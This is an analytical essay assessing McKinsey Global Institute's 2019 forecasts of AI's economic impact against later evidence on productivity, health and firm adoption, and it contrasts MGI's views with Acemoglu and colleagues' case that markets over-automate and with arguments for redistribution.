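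Technical capability has advanced faster than MGI assumed. In *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), MGI estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of American work hours. Soto, Thieu and Allen note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues cite the recent apparent solution of Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, as an example of AI speeding up research.

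People can disagree about whether such systems count as general AI, but MGI's assumption that general AI would not be in wide use by 2030 now looks doubtful. If that assumption is wrong, the mobility figures would be affected most. An office clerk can move to another sector if AI has automated clerical work and little else. But if the same system can also do much of the work in the new sector, a 70 percent chance of finding a job there within a year is probably too high.

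So far, firms have adopted these abilities much more slowly than AI developers have created them. Soto and colleagues explain that firms must fit AI into their own systems, often at high cost. Speeding up one task by 10 percent also does not raise a firm's output by 10 percent if other steps slow the work. For example, a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for someone to review it.

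Events have matched MGI's assumptions least on productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the American economist Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that data center construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. It also comes from higher demand, whereas MGI expects firms to produce more with the same labor. Furman sees some signs of such productivity gains too, but calls them "debatable and not large".

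In an interview reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*), Furman roughly estimated that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to American productivity in total since the end of 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. He guessed that perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI. Most have not really started, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it.

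American output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests that very little of this growth came from technological progress. It cites a measure that excludes the effects of adding equipment and of working people and machines harder, which grew by only 0.07 percent. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

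If technology added its historical 0.6 points a year to GDP from 2017 to 2026, it would therefore have to add 1.9 points a year until 2030 to reach the average of 1.0 in MGI's average scenario. Some acceleration is plausible, since Soto and colleagues point out that the gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment. In the Yicai interview, Furman expected American productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. Even if technology caused that whole increase on top of its usual 0.6 points, and Europe did equally well, technology would add 1.6 points a year, less than the 1.9 required.

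Longevity has not risen steadily either. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts American life expectancy at 78.6 years in 2017, 76.4 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 79.0 in 2024. Eurostat puts the EU figure at 80.9 years in 2017 and 81.7 in 2024. Over those seven years, the net gain from all causes averaged about 21 days a year in the United States and 42 in the EU, while the average scenario implies roughly 27 days a year from technology alone. These totals are a poor guide to what technology contributed, because the pandemic explains much of the American shortfall and vaccines limited the damage.

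The evidence that AI can improve health is much stronger than it was in 2019. MGI then cited IBM's Watson system in VoxEU, crediting it with almost doubling doctors' discovery rate for lung cancer. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomized trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which included about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier detection should save lives, but the trial results do not show how many, and MGI's longevity term depends on that number.

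Interim results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. A hospital could use the time saved to employ fewer radiologists or to screen more women, so the same software could serve cost-focused or innovation-focused adoption. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can read far more scans with AI.

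## What firms and governments are asked to do, and whether they have reason to

MGI's advice follows from the two choices that distinguish its scenarios. It asks firms to use technology to develop new products and markets, retrain their staff, and create new career paths for people in shrinking occupations. For example, a supermarket chain that installs self-checkouts could train some cashiers to run a home-delivery service.

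It asks governments to:

- fund research
- buy new technology and use it in public services
- widen access to digital tools
- set rules for data
- support retraining and job matching

In *Frontier tech like AI is changing the world*, an August 2019 World Economic Forum article, MGI's researchers called for a retraining effort comparable in scale to the 1944 GI Bill, which helped nearly eight million American veterans study or train. They also wanted schools to put more emphasis on technical skills and digital literacy.

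Governments have the most influence over technology in the sectors they already fund. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, note that public insurance covers 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion the United States spends on health care each year. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get American hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the share that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. This is good evidence that governments can spread a technology quickly. But a hospital can use electronic records to catch dangerous drug combinations or to send bills faster, and a subsidy for adoption doesn't favor either use.

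MGI expects three obstacles: lack of access, cost and complexity, and new risks from technology. Someone without a good internet connection can't take an online course. A small clinic may be able to afford diagnostic software but not the work of connecting the software to the clinic's patient records. If many clinics pool their records to train AI, a single data theft can harm far more people. The remedies can conflict, since strict data rules reduce the risk from data theft but make the software more expensive and harder to install.

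### Technological social responsibility

Most of this advice would cost firms money, at least at first. In *Can artificial intelligence help society as much as it helps business?*, a McKinsey Quarterly article also from August 2019, Bughin and Hazan explained why firms should follow it anyway. They proposed "technological social responsibility," which they defined as a conscious alignment of a firm's short- and medium-term goals with society's longer-term ones. They said it would bring higher productivity and growth, as well as the better reputation and easier relations with regulators that are the main benefits claimed for corporate social responsibility, an older, similar idea.

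Bughin and Hazan argue first that innovation pays better than cost cutting. In McKinsey's research, the companies that gain most from digital technology tend to focus on new products or markets, and they are more likely to keep or expand their workforce than to reduce it. Bughin and Hazan also argue that firms benefit from smooth transitions, because companies need skilled people to use new technology and less stressed workers are more productive. Workers who fear for their jobs may also spend less, which hurts sales.

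Some companies were already doing this in 2019. Walmart and the German software firm SAP were training their staff, and AT&T had partnered with more than 30 universities so that employees could qualify for digital jobs. Amazon and Facebook had raised their minimum pay to attract and keep workers. These examples show that large firms sometimes find it worthwhile to invest in workers, but McKinsey Quarterly gives no figures for what they earned from it. Firms also normally raise pay when workers are scarce, and they may lose interest in doing so once many people are looking for jobs.

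The evidence that innovators do better comes largely from McKinsey's own surveys, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting technology. A bigger problem is that success could lead to innovation rather than result from it. A company with a popular product has money to develop the next one and reason to hire, while a company with falling sales may have to cut costs. Advising the struggling company to innovate and hire would not give it the customers it lacks.

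Bughin and Hazan also write that good management could double welfare growth compared with the average scenario. Doubling is the top of MGI's range for its best scenario, and the gain goes to society as a whole. An executive deciding whether to retrain 500 clerks needs to know how much of that gain the company would keep.

A company that retrains a worker may keep very little of the benefit. Suppose it costs $10,000 to retrain a clerk, who then becomes worth $4,000 a year more to any employer. If the clerk stays for five years at the same pay, the company makes $10,000. If a competitor hires the clerk after one year, the company loses $6,000 and the competitor gets most of the benefit. Bughin and Hazan also recommend a more fluid labor market, which helps displaced workers but makes this kind of loss more likely. They complain that retraining is still an afterthought in many companies and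 call this shortsighted, but some of those companies may have correctly calculated that retraining would not be profitable for them.

The 2019 paper contains evidence of the same difficulty. Bughin and colleagues mapped uses of technology in retail and manufacturing and found some that are profitable but threaten jobs. A firm that follows its own interest has no reason to avoid them.

### The case that markets automate too much

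Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the opposing case in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019). They argued that technology displaces workers when machines take over existing tasks and raises demand for labor when it creates new tasks for people. In their view, businesses and researchers were putting too much effort into automation and too little into creating new tasks, which held back wages and productivity.

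Acemoglu and colleagues develop this argument for AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their example, an airline wants cheaper and more reliable aircraft maintenance, and either of two AI tools could help. One would guide untrained people through each repair, so the airline would no longer need expert mechanics. The other would make mechanics' training more valuable by helping them diagnose faults, suggesting tests and giving them realistic cases to practice on.

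They divide technological change into five types and conclude that only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. This is a stricter test than MGI's. If a bank launches a savings product run entirely by software, MGI would count it as innovation, even though it creates hardly any work for people.

Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why a firm might choose automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a worker earns $80,000 a year at a very profitable firm and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. A machine that does the same job for $70,000 saves the firm $10,000. But if the worker's next-best wage reflects what they would produce there, the economy spends $70,000 to free up labor worth only $60,000. The owners gain $10,000, the worker loses $20,000, and total income falls by $10,000. Managers facing a strong union may also want machines that weaken its bargaining position,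 and may avoid tools that make staff harder to replace.

Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The largest AI firms already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups often design products that those firms might buy. Acemoglu and colleagues add that many AI researchers see the field's highest goal as building machines that surpass people at everything.

Even if every manager cared only about profit and understood the consequences, firms might still automate too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which displaced workers spend less and every firm loses sales. Suppose a firm with 1 percent of all consumer sales replaces 100 workers and saves $2 million a year, and those workers cut their spending by $3 million. The firm loses about $30,000 in sales, and other firms lose the remaining $2.97 million. The firm therefore profits from replacing the workers whatever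 its competitors do.

This weakens the claim that firms should protect workers in order to protect demand. A company that raises wages also gets back only a small part of the extra spending. In the model, voluntary agreements between firms fail because each firm gains by breaking them, which is a serious problem for an idea that relies on the goodwill of chief executives. Retraining narrows but does not close the gap between what firms do and what would be best for all of them.

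This problem matters more the longer displaced workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that new tasks and occupations have largely made up for the work lost to automation in the past. If displaced workers quickly find equally good jobs, other firms lose few sales. Public help with retraining and job matching could therefore reduce the problem, even though individual firms have little reason to pay for that help.

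The argument for pro-worker AI also has weaknesses. Acemoglu and colleagues base their claim that firms are not choosing pro-worker tools on an "informal assessment", and they admit that investment in the different kinds of AI is hard to compare. They also expect AI to be better at assisting experts than at replacing them, partly because it is too unreliable to work alone, but that reason weakens as AI completes longer tasks without help.

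The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, objects to the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same ability can lower the pay of those who already had it. Mass education did this to people who could already read, yet nobody concludes that literacy is bad for workers. Gans also argues that governments should start from something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. He sees no link to such a market failure for most of the nine policy directions Acemoglu and colleagues propose, which include AI expertise in government, tougher competition policy, a stronger voice for workers and looser occupational licensing.

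This criticism is fair for much of the list, but less so for the tax proposal. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to replace them. A company may then automate a job that a person could do more cheaply before tax. Equalizing the two tax burdens would correct that directly, without requiring the government to decide which technologies are good for workers.

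MGI and Acemoglu and colleagues would probably approve of many of the same uses of AI, but they disagree about whether the pursuit of profit will lead firms to adopt them. If MGI is right, executives mostly need to learn where their own interests lie. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument implies that even well-informed executives will automate too much until governments change what is profitable.

### The policies MGI left out

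MGI modeled only actions that pay for themselves. It left out taxes, benefits, minimum wages and major education reform, though Bughin and colleagues concede that bolder measures may be needed. The restriction makes some sense, because 29 countries would make very different political choices. But taxes and benefits are the usual remedies for inequality, which gets worse in all of MGI's scenarios. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the call for a new GI Bill. Retraining on that scale would be a major education reform in most countries, so a government can't use MGI's results to judge whether it would be worth the money.

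In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study when governments should influence the direction of technology and when they should redistribute income instead. They find that steering does more good where safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering grow at first but then shrink, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

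If someone's work is worth $30,000 a year, a tool that raises its value by a third adds $10,000 to what they can earn. If machines have already reduced the value of that work to $3,000, the same improvement adds only $1,000, and the person needs another source of income. MGI could treat redistribution as a side issue because it assumed that general AI would not be in wide use by 2030. If that assumption is wrong, the policies it left out could matter more than the ones it modeled.

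In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap*, redistribution through a universal basic income raises the minimum standard of living but does not change firms' incentive to automate.

### What firms have done with AI

McKinsey's surveys are the most direct evidence on what firms want from AI. In 2025, 80 percent of respondents said their companies were pursuing efficiency. The CHRO Association's *Beyond Efficiency* reports that among that survey's "high performers", the companies getting the most out of AI, 82 percent also had growth goals for it and 79 percent had innovation goals. Only half of the other companies had each type of goal. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the high performers again pursued growth or innovation alongside efficiency.

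This is consistent with MGI's claim that innovators do better, but it blurs the line between innovating and cutting costs, since most firms want to cut costs and the successful ones have other goals as well. The successful firms also redesign their workflows and have more committed leaders, so it is hard to tell how much their goals contribute. And a company can say in a survey that it wants to innovate, then spend most of its AI budget on replacing call-center staff.

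An independent survey by Baslandze and colleagues found something broadly similar. American executives credited their gains from AI mainly to innovation and demand. This is their opinion of where the gains came from, which may differ from what their firms set out to do. Executives may also prefer this explanation to one that involves replacing people.

So far, fewer companies have reported AI-related job cuts than expected them. ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that in 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent said it had contributed to a decline, while about two-thirds reported little or no change. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39 percent. If these respondents overestimate by the same proportion as last year's, about 17 percent will see a reduction. These figures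 count organizations, not jobs, so a bank that cuts 10,000 posts may count the same as a shop that cuts two.

Firms can also reduce their need for workers without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. A company that uses AI to replace junior analysts would look the same in hiring figures alone as one that uses it to launch a product without adding staff. Slower hiring would also leave a gap in MGI's advice to firms, because an employer can retrain its own clerk but has no reason to retrain a graduate it never hired. If AI mainly reduces hiring, governments will have to take on more of the work of helping people.

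The evidence on retraining is fairly encouraging. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared people who went through federally funded American job training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only help with their job search. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, though the gain was about 25 percent smaller than for workers with low exposure.

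Among the exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. This supports MGI's case for retraining but casts some doubt on its emphasis on technical skills. Most of the data also come from before generative AI, when fewer people were trying to leave the same occupations at once and software could do less of the work they were retraining for.
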